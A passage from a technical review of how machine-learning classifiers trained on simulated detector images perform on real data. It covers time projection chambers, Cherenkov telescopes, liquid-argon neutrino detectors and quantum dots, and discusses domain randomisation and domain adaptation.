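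Programmers also simplify the physics. In *Machine learning method for 12C event classification and reconstruction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated a gas-filled time projection chamber that Fudan University was building. They left out one nuclear state because it is rarely excited, and one reaction because its tracks are short and easy to recognise. Their best network reached an F1 score of 0.99 on simulated test images, which they call an upper limit because the images also lack the structured noise of a real chamber.

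Even a simulation that varies the right settings covers only some of their values. Simulating air showers takes a lot of computing, so teams simulate a limited number of telescope directions, while the real telescope follows a source continuously. In *Deep-learning event reconstruction for the Cherenkov Telescope Array Observatory with CTLearn*, Lacave, Miener and Cerviño (2025) trained one general set of networks for LST-1 on all the simulated directions along the Crab Nebula's path, and ten specialised sets on narrow parts of it. In simulations, the specialised networks estimated energies better below about 500 GeV. On five hours of real observations, the general set was more sensitive at most energies. It was also trained on more images, so wider coverage may not be the only reason.

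Some events, such as electrical sparks in a gas chamber, are impossible to simulate well. Other effects are found only in real data, because nobody had thought of them. In *Analysis of the Cherenkov Telescope Array first Large-Sized Telescope real data*, Vuillaume, Jacquemont and colleagues (2021) observed the galaxy Markarian 501. Their network had done well on simulated images, but it placed the galaxy's gamma rays slightly to one side of the galaxy. Early checks suggested this was because the telescope pointed in a different direction on the night than in the simulation. Similarly, no one could have simulated the half-millimetre error in the position of SBND's wire plane, because the builders did not know about it.

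### The same models on simulated and real tracks

Researchers need real images with reliable labels to measure the whole gap, and few fields have them. Kuchera, Ramanujan and colleagues (2018) had such images for *Machine Learning Methods for Track Classification in the AT-TPC*. Their networks are long out of date, but their comparison is still unusually complete.

The AT-TPC at Michigan State University is a one-metre-long cylinder filled with gas, which serves as both the target and the detector. In a 12-day experiment in 2015, physicists fired argon nuclei into it and looked for nuclei that had bounced off protons. A strong magnetic field bends the proton's track into a spiral, which a person can easily recognise. The team labelled 2,689 real events by hand: 663 protons, 340 carbon nuclei and 1,686 "other" events.

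They also simulated 28,000 events of each class. For protons and carbon nuclei, the program calculated the tracks and the response of an ideal detector. The "other" events were a mixture that nobody could simulate accurately, so the team used uniform random noise instead.

The table gives F1 scores for separating protons from everything else. F1 is 2 × purity × efficiency / (purity + efficiency), so it is high only when purity and efficiency are both high.

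| Model | Trained and tested on simulation | Trained and tested on real events | Trained on simulation, tested on real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Simple neural network | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

All three models were nearly perfect on simulated events. On real events, two of them did no better than a program that labels everything a proton, which would score 0.40.

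The convolutional network's performance was 0.28 lower on real events than on simulated ones, and training on real events recovered 0.18 of that. It is harder to tell what caused the remaining 0.10. Real events are noisier and more varied, which could explain it, but the network also had only 2,151 of them to train on, compared with 60,000 simulated ones. More real events would probably not have helped much, though, because performance stopped improving after about 550.

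When the network had to distinguish all three classes, its F1 score for protons was 1.00 when it was trained and tested on simulated events, 0.93 when it was trained on real events, and 0.67 when it was trained on simulated events and tested on real ones. The test set of 538 real events contained only about 130 protons, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 means little.

### Adding the wrong noise made things worse

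Kuchera and colleagues then tried to make the simulated tracks more realistic by adding random points. They took the number of points and their charges from real data but scattered them evenly through the chamber. The network still scored 1.00 on simulated events, but its F1 score on real events fell from 0.72 to 0.55, and from 0.67 to 0.42 in the three-class version.

| Training events | Purity on real events | Efficiency on real events |
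|---|---|---|
| Two classes, clean tracks | 90% | 60% |
| Two classes, added noise | 39% | 91% |
| Three classes, clean tracks | 96% | 52% |
| Three classes, added noise | 27% | 99% |

With a purity of 27% and an efficiency of 99%, the last network must have labelled about 90% of all events as protons.

A likely reason is that random noise without structure replaced the "other" events in training, so any training event with visible structure was a proton or a carbon nucleus. A network trained on clean tracks could reject any messy event, so it missed many real protons but kept the purity high. A network trained on tracks with added noise had to accept messy events that contained some structure. Real sparks and cosmic rays also have structure, so it accepted them too. The study did not test this explanation, but Kuchera and colleagues conclude that the simulation needs to reproduce the structure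 of real noise.

Real labels were far more useful than extra simulation. A network trained from scratch on a million simulated events scored 0.44 on real ones. After further training on 2,151 labelled real events, it scored 0.91, about the same as the network trained without the simulation. Gamma-ray astronomers can't use this solution because they cannot label real flashes by eye.

### Simulated neutrinos on real images

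If real noise is too complicated to simulate, physicists can record it and add only the signal by simulation. Acciarri and colleagues did this for MicroBooNE. To train a network that finds neutrinos on one wire plane, they prepared each neutrino image in four steps:

1. They simulated a neutrino interaction in a detector without dead wires.
2. They took a real image from a moment when the neutrino beam was off. It contained cosmic-ray tracks, real noise and dead wires.
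3. They scaled both images so that an ordinary muon track had a brightness of 1, and removed everything below 0.5.
4. They erased the simulated signal on every wire that was dead in the real image, then combined the two.

The network had to distinguish these images from real images that contained no neutrino. The method produces images with the correct dead wires, real cosmic rays, and any noise strong enough to pass the threshold, whether or not anyone understands that noise.

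The neutrino's own signal is still simulated, however. If the simulated wires respond a little differently from real ones, the training images contain a misleading clue, because only the neutrino images have simulated pixels in them. A network could learn to recognise the simulation instead of the neutrino. It would then score well on every test image made in the same way and fail on real neutrinos. (Adding simulated cosmic-ray tracks to the other images would weaken this clue, since both classes would then contain simulated pixels.)

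The team checked for one such clue by making the simulated neutrinos brighter or dimmer without retraining the network. If the network relied on a brightness mismatch, larger mismatches should have raised its neutrino scores. Changes of 30% or more lowered them instead, which is good evidence that the network was not simply detecting pixels of the wrong brightness.

For a network that used all three wire planes, dimming the neutrinos by just 5% let about 15% more of them pass a strict threshold of 0.99. The team believed its brightness calibration was accurate to within 5%, so an error within that margin could noticeably change the number of neutrinos it counted. The test covered only brightness. The team left several other effects for later work: the shape of the pulses, the effect of the noise filter on the neutrino signal, the loss of drifting electrons, and distortions from positive ions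 that build up in the argon.

Finally, the team ran the network on real neutrino candidates that an independent analysis had selected. The network found some of them, so it had learned something about real neutrinos, but it found fewer than the 50% expected at the chosen threshold. Part of the shortfall may be because some candidates were not neutrinos and others were of a kind missing from the training set. Acciarri and colleagues also suspect that the simulated detector response differs from the real one.

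### Why reading every pixel is riskier

The usual analysis of Cherenkov images removes pixels that seem to contain only noise, then describes the rest with about ten numbers, including the total light and the length and width of the flash. These numbers are called Hillas parameters, after the physicist who proposed them in 1985. A random forest uses them, rather than the pixels, to separate gamma rays from protons.

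This method is less exposed to errors in the simulated noise. The night sky adds 1.76 photoelectrons to each of the 1,855 pixels in LST-1's camera, or about 3,260 per image, while the faintest flashes that Vuillaume and colleagues accepted had about 50. If the simulated sky is 5% too dark, a simulated image lacks about 160 photoelectrons, three times the light of such a flash. A network can partly distinguish the missing light from a shower because it is spread over the whole camera, but it affects every pixel in the network's input. Removing the noise pixels removes most of this error from the random forest's input.

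Vuillaume and colleagues measured the difference on the Crab Nebula, where the sky was much brighter than in their standard simulation. They corrected the simulation by adding Poisson noise to each pixel, with a mean equal to the missing light. This works because photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the sum of their means. For example, going from 1.76 to 2.34 photoelectrons requires noise with a mean of 0.58.

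They retrained both methods on the corrected images and set the thresholds so that each method let through about the same amount of background. The table shows how many standard deviations (σ) the signal rose above that background.

| Method | Standard simulation | With added sky noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on summary numbers | 12.0σ | 11.9σ |
| Network on all pixels | 12.5σ | 14.3σ |

The network clearly outperformed the random forest in simulations, but on real data almost all of its advantage depended on correcting for the sky. It found 476 gamma rays with the correction and 395 without it. These figures come from a single pair of observations, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

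Summary numbers are also easier to check than full images. Physicists can plot the widths of real and simulated flashes and compare the curves, as *First application of the optimised next neighbour cleaning to data* does for the width and length of Crab Nebula showers. No such plot can show whether all combinations of 1,855 pixel values are realistic.

Models other than deep networks can also fail on real detector data. In the AT-TPC study, logistic regression was the simplest model, but its input was the charge in 8,000 small volumes, and it failed on real events. Classifiers that use summary numbers can be at risk too. Pagliaro and La Barbera describe a test on simulated images from the ASTRI Mini-Array, a group of small telescopes on Tenerife. Without the width of the flash, the quality factor of a random forest using one telescope fell by 25%, from 4.04 to 3.01. (The quality factor is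 the efficiency for gamma rays divided by the square root of the share of background that gets through.) A classifier that depends so heavily on one number is vulnerable to anything that changes that number, such as mirrors that blur the image more than the simulation does.

### Night-sky light and pixel cleaning at LST-1

The LST-1 team has studied the gap between simulated and real data in more detail than most, and found that a network can perform better when it uses fewer pixels.

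Night-sky background is the light that reaches the camera when there is no shower. It comes from stars, the Moon and a faint glow of the atmosphere, and it changes with the part of the sky, the weather and the phase of the Moon. *Deep Learning and IACT* (2024) describes measuring it in images taken at random moments.

Pixel cleaning removes pixels that probably contain only this light. In the simulations of François and colleagues, strict cleaning kept a pixel if it had more than 8 photoelectrons, or more than 4 and a neighbour above 8. The pixel also needed at least two surviving neighbours. This left an average of about 37 of the 1,855 pixels, and 20% of the images had no pixels left.

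The light version used the same two thresholds but did not require surviving neighbours. It then added three rings of pixels around each pixel it had kept, even an isolated one, which left about 220 pixels. The extra pixels matter because the dim edges of a faint shower fall below the thresholds but help to show what kind of particle caused the shower.

A brighter sky also changes which pixels remain after cleaning. If the noise followed a Poisson distribution exactly, about one pixel per image would reach 8 photoelectrons by chance at the Crab Nebula's normal sky level, and about five would with moonlight. Strict cleaning removes most of these pixels because they are isolated, but light cleaning keeps each of them along with its neighbours. A simulation with the wrong sky level therefore produces the wrong pixel values and the wrong shape for the selected area.

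The team's 2025 tests confirmed that the sky level matters a lot. Matching the simulated level to the real one improved every model they tried, and worked better than domain adaptation on the same telescope. Before matching, the random forest was less affected than the networks by the differences between simulated and real images. The network outperformed it once the sky levels matched, especially at low energies.

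### Fixing the arrival times

Matching the sky level made the charges in cleaned images agree well with real data, but the arrival times still differed. The camera records each pixel's light for 40 nanoseconds, and the software uses the time of the signal's peak as the arrival time. The distribution of these times depended on the sky level and the camera settings.

The team could not discard the times without losing information that helps identify the particle. Light from a gamma-ray shower sweeps smoothly across the camera, while light from a proton shower crosses it in a less orderly way. Pagliaro and La Barbera report that, in simulations of the ASTRI Mini-Array, adding timing information improved sensitivity by up to 50% below about 1.5 TeV (1,500 GeV).

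Grolleron and colleagues instead used relative times, clipping and random smearing to hide the parts of the timing that the simulation got wrong.

Using relative times removes any constant delay. Suppose the three brightest pixels of a simulated flash peak at 18, 19 and 20 nanoseconds. If the real camera starts recording 3 nanoseconds earlier, the same flash peaks at 21, 22 and 23. Subtracting the average of the three times gives −1, 0 and 1 in both cases, which removes the delay and keeps the order of the pixels.

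They also tried subtracting a charge-weighted average over all pixels, but using the three brightest pixels was more robust, probably because of noise. After light cleaning, 220 pixels with 1.76 photoelectrons of sky light each would contain almost 400 photoelectrons of noise, far more than a faint shower contributes. The weighted average would then depend mostly on the noise, whereas the three brightest pixels usually belong to the shower.

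The team dealt with the different spread by clipping the times. Any time below 4 nanoseconds became 4, and any time above 25 became 25. They tried several ranges and chose the most robust. A pixel without shower light can peak at any moment in the recording, so clipping probably works by removing extreme values that depend more on the camera than on the shower.

A smaller difference remained, so during training the team added a small Gaussian random number to the times in each event. This smearing hides fine details that exist only in the simulation, which stops the network from relying on them. It must also hide some real detail, so it should be no larger than the mismatch requires.

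Grolleron and colleagues could have improved the simulation until the times matched, but decided against it because it would have taken a lot of work on the camera's timing and the simulation for very little gain. Lacave and colleagues, who developed their networks separately, also use relative times.

### Six hours of the Crab Nebula

In the 2025 version, the team trained on showers from one angle, 20 degrees from the vertical, and tested on observations within 2 degrees of that angle. They trained the new networks on simulated showers from all directions up to 38 degrees from the vertical, with several levels of sky light, and tested them on about six hours of Crab Nebula observations made between September 2025 and February 2026.

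The standard method in the table is the random forest. Sensitivity is the brightness of the faintest source the telescope could detect in a given time.

| Network input | Sensitivity compared with the standard method |
|---|---|
| Strictly cleaned images | Better below 200 GeV, worse above |
| Lightly cleaned images | Better below 1 TeV, by a factor of 3 at 80 GeV; similar above 1 TeV |
| All pixels | About the same as with strict cleaning |

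A factor of 3 gain means that the standard method would need nine times as much observing time to detect the same faint source, if random fluctuations of the background were the only limit. At low energies, errors in estimating the background matter more than random fluctuations, and longer observations do not reduce these errors. The lightly cleaned images may help with them too, because they gave a better ratio of signal to background.

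The simulations of François and colleagues correctly predicted that light cleaning would beat strict cleaning, but not that using all pixels would be worse than light cleaning. They therefore reproduced the dim edges of the shower accurately, but not the rest of the frame, where most pixels hold only noise.

Light cleaning is a good compromise because it removes most of the badly simulated noise with little loss, whereas strict cleaning also removes useful light. This also suits the new observatory, which plans to delete these pixels anyway to save storage space.

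The team also measured the Crab Nebula's brightness at different energies. The measurements from the random forest and from the networks with strict and light cleaning agreed within their statistical errors. This agreement is an important check on the networks' acceptance, but six hours of data could be too little to reveal a modest bias. The network with light cleaning also produced a measurement at 50 GeV, which shows its advantage for faint showers.

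The Crab Nebula is a single, unusually bright source, and Grolleron and colleagues plan to test the method on more data and other sources. If they chose the clipping range using the same observations, the measured gain may be slightly too high.

Their explanation that badly simulated noise caused the poor result with all pixels still needs a direct test. Using MicroBooNE's method, the team could simulate showers without night-sky light and add them to the real images that LST-1 takes at random moments. If a network trained on these images did as well with all pixels as with light cleaning, badly simulated noise would be the cause. If it still did worse, the problem would have another cause, perhaps the simulated showers or the training.

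## Does training on varied simulated detectors make a classifier robust?

When physicists can't make a simulation match the real detector exactly, they can simulate many slightly different detectors and train one network on images from all of them. They hope the network will treat the real detector as one more variation. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. *Sensoformer* (2026) contrasts it with domain adaptation, which needs images from the target instrument during training. With domain randomisation, a team can train the network before the instrument has recorded anything.

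### The recipe

1. List the detector settings that are uncertain or change over time, such as noise, gain and electron lifetime.
2. Use calibration records to choose a range for each setting.
3. Draw a random value for each setting from its range.
4. Simulate a batch of images with these values.
5. Train the network on the batch, then go back to step 3.

In *A deep learning approach to identify local structures*, Madsen, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on simulated electron microscopy images, with new values for the focus, lens aberrations, electron dose and camera response drawn at every training step.

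If φ stands for the detector settings, *f*(*x*) for the network's output and *L* for its error, training minimises

average over φ of [average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over images from detector φ].

The network therefore learns the single rule that works best for the mixture of detectors, which may not be the best rule for any one of them.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The simulated ranges have to include the real detector's settings. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a paper on learned robot control, states this as the condition for the method to work. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of settings grows. If each of ten ranges has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the settings are independent, all ten contain it about 60% of the time. A network may still work slightly outside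 its training ranges, but the training gives no assurance that it will.

Making every range very wide also has a drawback. Suppose a classifier receives two readings that both average +1 for signal and −1 for background. The first has noise of 1 and a drifting offset, while the second has noise of 1.5 and no offset. If training images have random offsets with standard deviation *s*, the best rule gives the first reading a weight of 1/(1 + *s*²) and the second a weight of 1/1.5², or 0.44. It then classifies the input as signal if the weighted sum is positive.

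| Spread of offsets in training | Accuracy with no offset | With an offset of 1 | With an offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 81% | 66% |
| 1 | 87% | 83% | 73% |
| 3 | 79% | 79% | 78% |

With a spread of 3, the offset hardly matters, but only because the classifier gives almost no weight to its better reading. It loses 10 points on a detector with no fault. A spread of 1 is a sensible compromise if offsets of 2 are rare.

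The example somewhat overstates the harm of training on a wide range, because two readings are too few to estimate the offset. A real image may have thousands of empty pixels, and a network could learn to estimate the offset or the noise level from those and adjust its rule.

### ICARUS and SBND

The most detailed test of training on varied simulated detectors comes from the two liquid-argon neutrino detectors at Fermilab. Before anyone can classify a particle there, software has to identify the parts of each wire's signal that contain charge and discard the rest. Abratenko and colleagues trained networks to do this on the first two of the three wire planes, where it is hardest. This task is segmentation rather than classification, but any later classifier receives only what these networks keep.

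Each network takes three images as input: the filtered wire signals, a map of where signals on two planes coincide in time, and a map of where they coincide on all three. For ICARUS, the team made one training set with all detector settings at their normal values and another in which the simulation drew new values for ten settings every ten events.

| Setting | Normal value | Values drawn |
|---|---|---|
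| Noise shared by channels | 1 | Bell curve, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Independent noise | 1 | Bell curve, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Electron lifetime | 5 ms | Evenly from 2 to 10 ms |
| Gain (one value for each of three planes) | 1 | Bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Amplifier shaping time (one value for each of three planes) | 1.3 µs | Bell curve, standard deviation 0.05 µs |
| Pulse shape on the middle plane | Shape 7 of 15 | Any of the 15 shapes |

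The shaping time determines how wide the amplifier makes each pulse. The pulse shape varies because in some places the middle wires catch part of the passing charge, which makes the pulse less two-sided.

SBND varies less than ICARUS, so the team saved computation by smearing the filtered images in time and rescaling their pixels by about 5% instead of rerunning the simulation. These changes do not alter the two coincidence maps. The team considers this acceptable because the real variations in SBND are too small to affect coincidences much.

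The team then tested the ICARUS networks on three stress samples, each at or beyond the edge of the range seen in the detector's operation. One had 20% more noise, one had an electron lifetime of 2.5 milliseconds, and one had wires that caught charge at the highest level found anywhere in the detector. For comparison, the team also ran the traditional method, which mainly looks for signals above a threshold on each wire. Each method's score was the efficiency times the purity of the stretches of signal it found.

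On the first plane, the stress samples made little difference to any method. On the middle plane, 20% more noise lowered the traditional method's score by 7%. The networks' scores did not fall, even for the network trained only at normal settings. *DNN-based Signal Processing for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers* (Bhat, Putnam and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that varied training did not meaningfully improve the overall scores.

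So these networks' resistance to noise did not come from the randomised settings. The varied training set included almost no such noise, because with a standard deviation of 5%, an increase of 20% or more occurs about once in 32,000 draws.

### Why the networks may have resisted noise

Abratenko and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the networks rely on the shapes of tracks and on agreement between planes, which are less sensitive to noise than a threshold on one wire. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If software flags any reading above three times the normal noise, pure noise passes in about 1 of 740 readings, rising to 1 of 160 if the noise increases by 20%. If the noise on different planes is independent, the chance that two given wires on different planes both pass at the same moment is 1 in 550,000 at normal noise and still only 1 in 26,000 with the extra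 noise.

The second reason is that the particles themselves vary widely. The training images already include faint and bright deposits, tracks at many angles, and branching showers, which may be more variety than any plausible change in the detector would add.

The team has done part of the experiment that would test the first idea. It trained networks for SBND with one of the three inputs missing. Leaving out the two-plane map reduced performance by less than 1%. The wire signals mattered most for tracks whose charge arrives over a long time, and the three-plane map mattered more for showers. But the team did not combine these omissions with the stress samples. If agreement between planes protects the networks, the performance of a network trained without either map should drop more when the noise rises. Bhat and colleagues have published ICARUS images with normal, varied and stressed settings,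 including the coincidence maps, so another group could run this test now.

Testing the second idea would require a training set with little variety, such as straight tracks at a few angles. If variety among particles makes networks robust, a network trained on this set should be fragile. Raising the noise until the networks fail would also help, because the 20% increase that hurt the traditional method doesn't show how much noise the networks can tolerate.

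### Dead wires

To prepare the network for dead wires, the team blanked a band of neighbouring wires at a random position on each plane during training. The width of the band followed a bell curve with a mean of 10 wires and a standard deviation of 5. In a simulated SBND event with a dead region, a network trained this way correctly ignored it. A network trained without blanking marked signals on the dead wires, although its output elsewhere remained reasonable.

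The coincidence maps may explain the false signals. A dead wire records nothing, but the other two planes still record charge that passed the same spot, and Bhat and colleagues describe the two-plane map as a map of coincidences between those other planes. A network whose training data included no dead wires would then receive evidence of charge without a matching pulse. Retraining without the two-plane map would test this guess.

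The published evidence on dead wires is a picture of one event, which is too little to estimate how often false signals occur. The width of the blanked bands also matters. SBND has two dead blocks of 32 channels. If 32 neighbouring wires on one plane failed together, the gap would be more than four standard deviations wider than the average band in training. Drawing some training bands from the detector's actual list of faults would be an easy precaution.

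More noise only makes familiar signals harder to recognise, whereas a dead wire creates a pattern not found in the training images. Bhat and colleagues warn that the networks may behave unpredictably if the detector's configuration changes substantially, and may then need new kinds of training samples.

### GADGET II

All of these tests used simulated images, apart from a check of SBND's network on real cosmic rays. Wheeler, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on real images in *Object Detection with Deep Learning for Rare Event Search*. They used GADGET II, a gas-filled time projection chamber at Michigan State University, to look for a rare nuclear decay that releases a proton and an alpha particle at almost the same time. The detector recorded about 68 million events. Selecting by energy and track length still left 3.4 million events, and the team had no labelled real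 examples of the decay to train on.

The team first fitted the simulation to the detector. A program adjusted seven parameters until simulated images of a common decay closely matched real ones. The parameters were the spread of the electrons along and across the drift direction, the gas gain, the gas pressure, the particle energy, the threshold of each readout pad, and the spread of charge between pads. For each training image, the simulation then drew every parameter from a bell curve centred on its fitted value, out to two standard deviations. Fitting first helps because a range centred on the right value can be narrower and still include the real detector.

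The network is an object detector that draws a box around the track and around each bright spot where a particle deposits most of its energy as it stops. Two bright spots suggest two particles. A separate program searches for double peaks in the signal over time, to identify tracks that point straight at the readout plane and appear as a single blob.

Two people looked through about 25,000 real events and flagged 271. Closer analysis confirmed 135 as two-particle events, of which 28 were strong candidates for the kind of decay the team was looking for. At a low threshold, the software found all 135 but raised many false alarms. At a somewhat higher threshold, it found all 28 strong candidates and 105 of the other 107, with about 30% fewer false alarms. At the highest threshold, its purity and efficiency were both about 80%, and it raised 78% fewer false alarms than the people had.

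This is an impressive result for a network trained on only about 200 simulated images, though it had been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. A network that found 28 out of 28 events could still miss up to 10% of such events in the long run. The larger problem is that Wheeler and colleagues report no comparison with a network trained on the fitted simulation without the variations. The variations may have been essential, but the fit may instead explain most of the network's success, and two bright spots may simply be easy to recognise.

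The most common cause of false alarms among the human evaluators was a noisy pad at one end of a track, which looks like a second particle. None of the seven parameters represents a noisy pad. The software removes isolated stray hits before the image reaches the network, but a noisy pad next to a track is harder to remove. Adding noisy pads to the training images of single particles would address the problem directly.

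### What the quantum-dot studies found

Two older studies of quantum dots did make the missing comparison on real images. Quantum dots are tiny regions of a semiconductor that trap single electrons and could serve as the basic units of a quantum computer. To set up a device, physicists vary two voltages and record an electrical signal at each combination. In the resulting image, lines mark electrons entering or leaving a dot, and the pattern of lines shows whether the device has formed one dot or two.

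Darulová, Troyer and Cassidy (2020), in *Evaluation of synthetic and experimental training data in supervised machine learning*, trained convolutional networks to tell one dot from two, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They sorted their real images by quality, and the last column below includes many poor ones.

| Training images | Ideal real images | Good real images | All real images |
|---|---|---|---|
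| Simulated, no noise | 87% | 72% | 65% |
| Simulated, with noise | 88% | 71% | 63% |
| Good real images | 91% | 81% | 73% |
| Simulated without noise, plus real images of all qualities | 94% | 83% | 77% |

Adding noise to the simulation had almost no effect, whereas adding real images improved the results in every column. The team also tested each type of noise separately. On ideal images, weak white noise (independent in every pixel) raised accuracy from 87% to 89%, and the strongest setting lowered it to 82%. Sudden jumps in the current gave 89% at best. Results varied by 3 to 8 points between repeats, so these differences are weak evidence at most. Still, the drop with strong white noise would be expected from a range that is too wide.

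A year later, *Toward Robust Autotuning of Noisy Quantum Dot Devices* (2021) reported a very different result. The task had five classes: no dot, a single dot on the left, in the centre or on the right, and a double dot. The researchers trained 20 networks for each version of the simulation and tested them on real images.

| Noise in the simulation | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
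| Slow fluctuations (1/*f* noise) | 66% |
| White noise | 67% |
| Sudden jumps in the sensor's reading | 70% |
| All types together | 92% |
| All types together, with a network redesigned for noisy images | 95% |

The networks trained on noiseless images scored 94% on simulated images but only 49% on images from the real device. Cleaning up the real images instead of adding noise to the simulated ones raised accuracy only to 52%. Adding jumps that shift the dot itself, or the curved response of the sensor, did not help on its own.

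The two studies differ in many ways, including the materials and the number of classes, but how they chose the noise probably matters. Darulová and colleagues drew its strength at random from a fixed range and concluded that their noise did not match the experiment. The 2021 team adjusted each noise level according to how well the resulting classifier did on 214 labelled real images. It then widened the range and centred it on 1.5 times the fitted level so that the training set would include poor images. Unlike the similar approach at GADGET II, this method needs labels.

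The preparation of the images may also matter. The 2021 networks received the difference between neighbouring pixels, which brings out the lines but amplifies independent noise relative to a slowly changing background. A network trained without noise would be especially badly prepared for such images. The final noisy training set was also about seven times as large as the noiseless one, which may explain part of the gain.

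The 95% is still good evidence, because the test set contained none of the images used to adjust the noise, and 171 of its 542 images came from a second device that was not used in the adjustment. The team also used its noise model to train another network to judge image quality. The classifier's accuracy was 96% on the real images that this network rated as high quality and 69% on the few it rated as low quality, so some images were still too poor for the classifier even after it had been trained with noise.

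### What followed

Noisy simulation has since become standard in this field. *QDFlow* (Buterakos, Kalantre and colleagues, 2025) presents an open simulator with adjustable noise. In *From Simulation to Experiment*, Díaz Moreno, Khalili and colleagues (2025) used this simulator to train five types of network on up to about 126,000 simulated images with several kinds of noise, blur and sensor faults. They tested the networks on more simulated images, images from newly simulated devices, and the 756 real images from the 2021 study.

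Fifty combinations of network, training-set size and image scaling ranked in nearly the same order on the two simulated tests, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation with the ranking on real images was only 0.51 for the first simulated test and 0.46 for the second, which used newly simulated devices. The convolutional network was the best on simulated images but not on real ones.

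Testing a network on new randomly simulated detectors therefore has the same weakness as any other simulated test. The new detectors' settings are drawn from the same ranges as those used in training, and anything the simulator leaves out is missing from both sets.

*Robust Quantum Dots Charge Autotuning Using Neural Network Uncertainty* (2024) instead trained only on measured images, because simulated ones would add a distribution shift and could make the network's estimates of its own uncertainty less reliable. The dataset had only 38 large images, from three types of device, which were cut into small patches. In the best case, the tuning procedure set the device correctly more than 99% of the time.

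Larger collections now exist. *Reconstructing Quantum Dot Charge Stability Diagrams with Diffusion Models* (2026) draws on a Delft collection selected from about 120,000 measurements, but keeps only 9,850 images, all with clear lines. A classifier trained on such a selection would again be exposed to too little noise.

### Practice with one distortion may not help against another

The 2021 results show signs of this problem. Training with white noise alone left accuracy at 67%, and only the combination of noise types raised it above 90%. *Contrastive Learning for Robust Representations of Neutrino Data* (Wilkinson, Radev and Alonso-Monsalve, 2025) provides a more recent and more worrying example.

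In one study, researchers trained a network to identify five types of particle in three-dimensional images from a simulated liquid-argon detector. During training, they used general-purpose augmentations such as rotating and shifting each image, dropping some of its points, and rescaling the charge of each point at random. They then tested the network on detectors with altered electronics, drawing the values of nine settings at random. The standard deviations were small for some settings, such as the gain (2%), and reached 20% for the pedestal voltage, which affects the offset. Accuracy was 87% on the normal detector and 54% on one of the altered ones.

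This is surprising because the altered electronics rescale charges, drop points and shift positions, which seem to be the same kinds of changes the network was trained on. One possible explanation is that the augmentation rescaled each point independently, so the errors largely averaged out along a track, whereas a change in gain or offset affects all points together. Wilkinson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

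They also simulated the detector again with different values for the electric field, the spread of the drifting electrons and the electron lifetime, all within physically realistic ranges. Adding this to the general augmentations brought only marginal gains, even on test images with the same settings altered. They judged the realistic changes too weak and not worth the computing time.

That verdict applies to their method, though, not to all randomised training. They used the new images to pretrain the network to match altered copies of the same event, which works poorly if the copies are too similar. With the general augmentations, the same pretraining followed by ordinary training kept accuracy between 84.5% and 87.3% on all the altered detectors. The augmentations were evidently useful, but ordinary training alone did not get their full benefit.

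The contrast with ICARUS probably comes from the difference in tasks. The ICARUS network only has to detect whether charge is present. A particle classifier also depends on how much charge there is, since a slow proton leaves far more per centimetre than a fast muon, and an error in the electronics directly changes the measured amount. The ICARUS result is therefore weak support for leaving the variations out when training a classifier.

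A team can check how far its training carries over to new artefacts by holding back one artefact at a time. For the liquid-argon test grid with six artefacts, it would train six networks, each on a different five, and test each network on the one left out. If the network trained without dead channels fails on them, a fault missing from the team's list could do similar harm.

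## Can a model be trained to ignore which detector an image came from?

Varied training data protects a network only against changes that someone thought to simulate. Domain adaptation instead uses real images to account for the changes. The network trains on labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones together, and an extra term in the loss penalises differences between the internal features of the two sources. If the features no longer differ between the two sources, a rule learned on simulated images may also work on real ones.

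The features are usually the numbers that the network computes just before its final scores. Training minimises

classification error on simulated images + *w* × (difference between simulated and real features),

where *w* is a weight that the researchers choose. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the difference.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar images are within each set and across the two sets. If *z* stands for the features of a simulated image and *z*\* for those of a real one,

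MMD² = average *k*(*z*, *z*′) + average *k*(*z*\*, *z*\*′) − 2 × average *k*(*z*, *z*\*).

The kernel *k* measures how similar two feature vectors are. It is usually exp(−*d*²/2ε²), where *d* is the distance between the vectors and ε sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If both sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose there is only one feature and ε is 1. Two simulated images have values of 0 and 1, and two real images have values of 1 and 2. The similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. The average similarity is 0.803 within each set (counting each image paired with itself) and 0.587 between the sets. MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or 0.43. Training can reduce it to zero by changing the network so that the real images also get values of 0 and 1.

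If the real images start at 10 and 11, the similarity across the sets is practically zero and MMD² is 1.61. At 11 and 12 it is still 1.61, so the penalty can't guide training toward bringing the sets closer together. A larger ε would help but would make small differences harder to detect. Pandya and colleagues list this sensitivity to the kernel among the weaknesses of MMD, along with bias in small samples and difficulty with large numbers of features.

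Their method, SIDDA, uses optimal transport instead, which measures how far one set of features has to move to cover the other. In the example, the average distance is 1 for real values of 1 and 2, 10 for 10 and 11, and 11 for 11 and 12, so the slope never disappears. The exact calculation is slow, so SIDDA uses a smoothed version called the Sinkhorn divergence. This divergence behaves like MMD when the smoothing is heavy and approaches the true transport distance as the smoothing decreases. SIDDA reduces the smoothing as the two sets come together and automatically adjusts the weights of the two training terms.

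The table shows accuracy on the unlabelled kind of image. The symmetric network has quarter turns and mirror reflections built into its kernels.

| Change between the two sets | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with SIDDA | Symmetric network with SIDDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to handwritten digits | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Blur added to handwritten digits | 75% | 86% | 93% |
| Optical to radar satellite images | 31% | 37% | 48% |

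The symmetric network reached 70% on the noisy digits without SIDDA, so most of its lead came from combining the two. Adaptation helped much less with the radar images. A river reflects radar waves differently from visible light, and alignment can only use patterns that exist in both kinds of image. Adaptation also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on the optical images by about 5 points.

### Training against a second network

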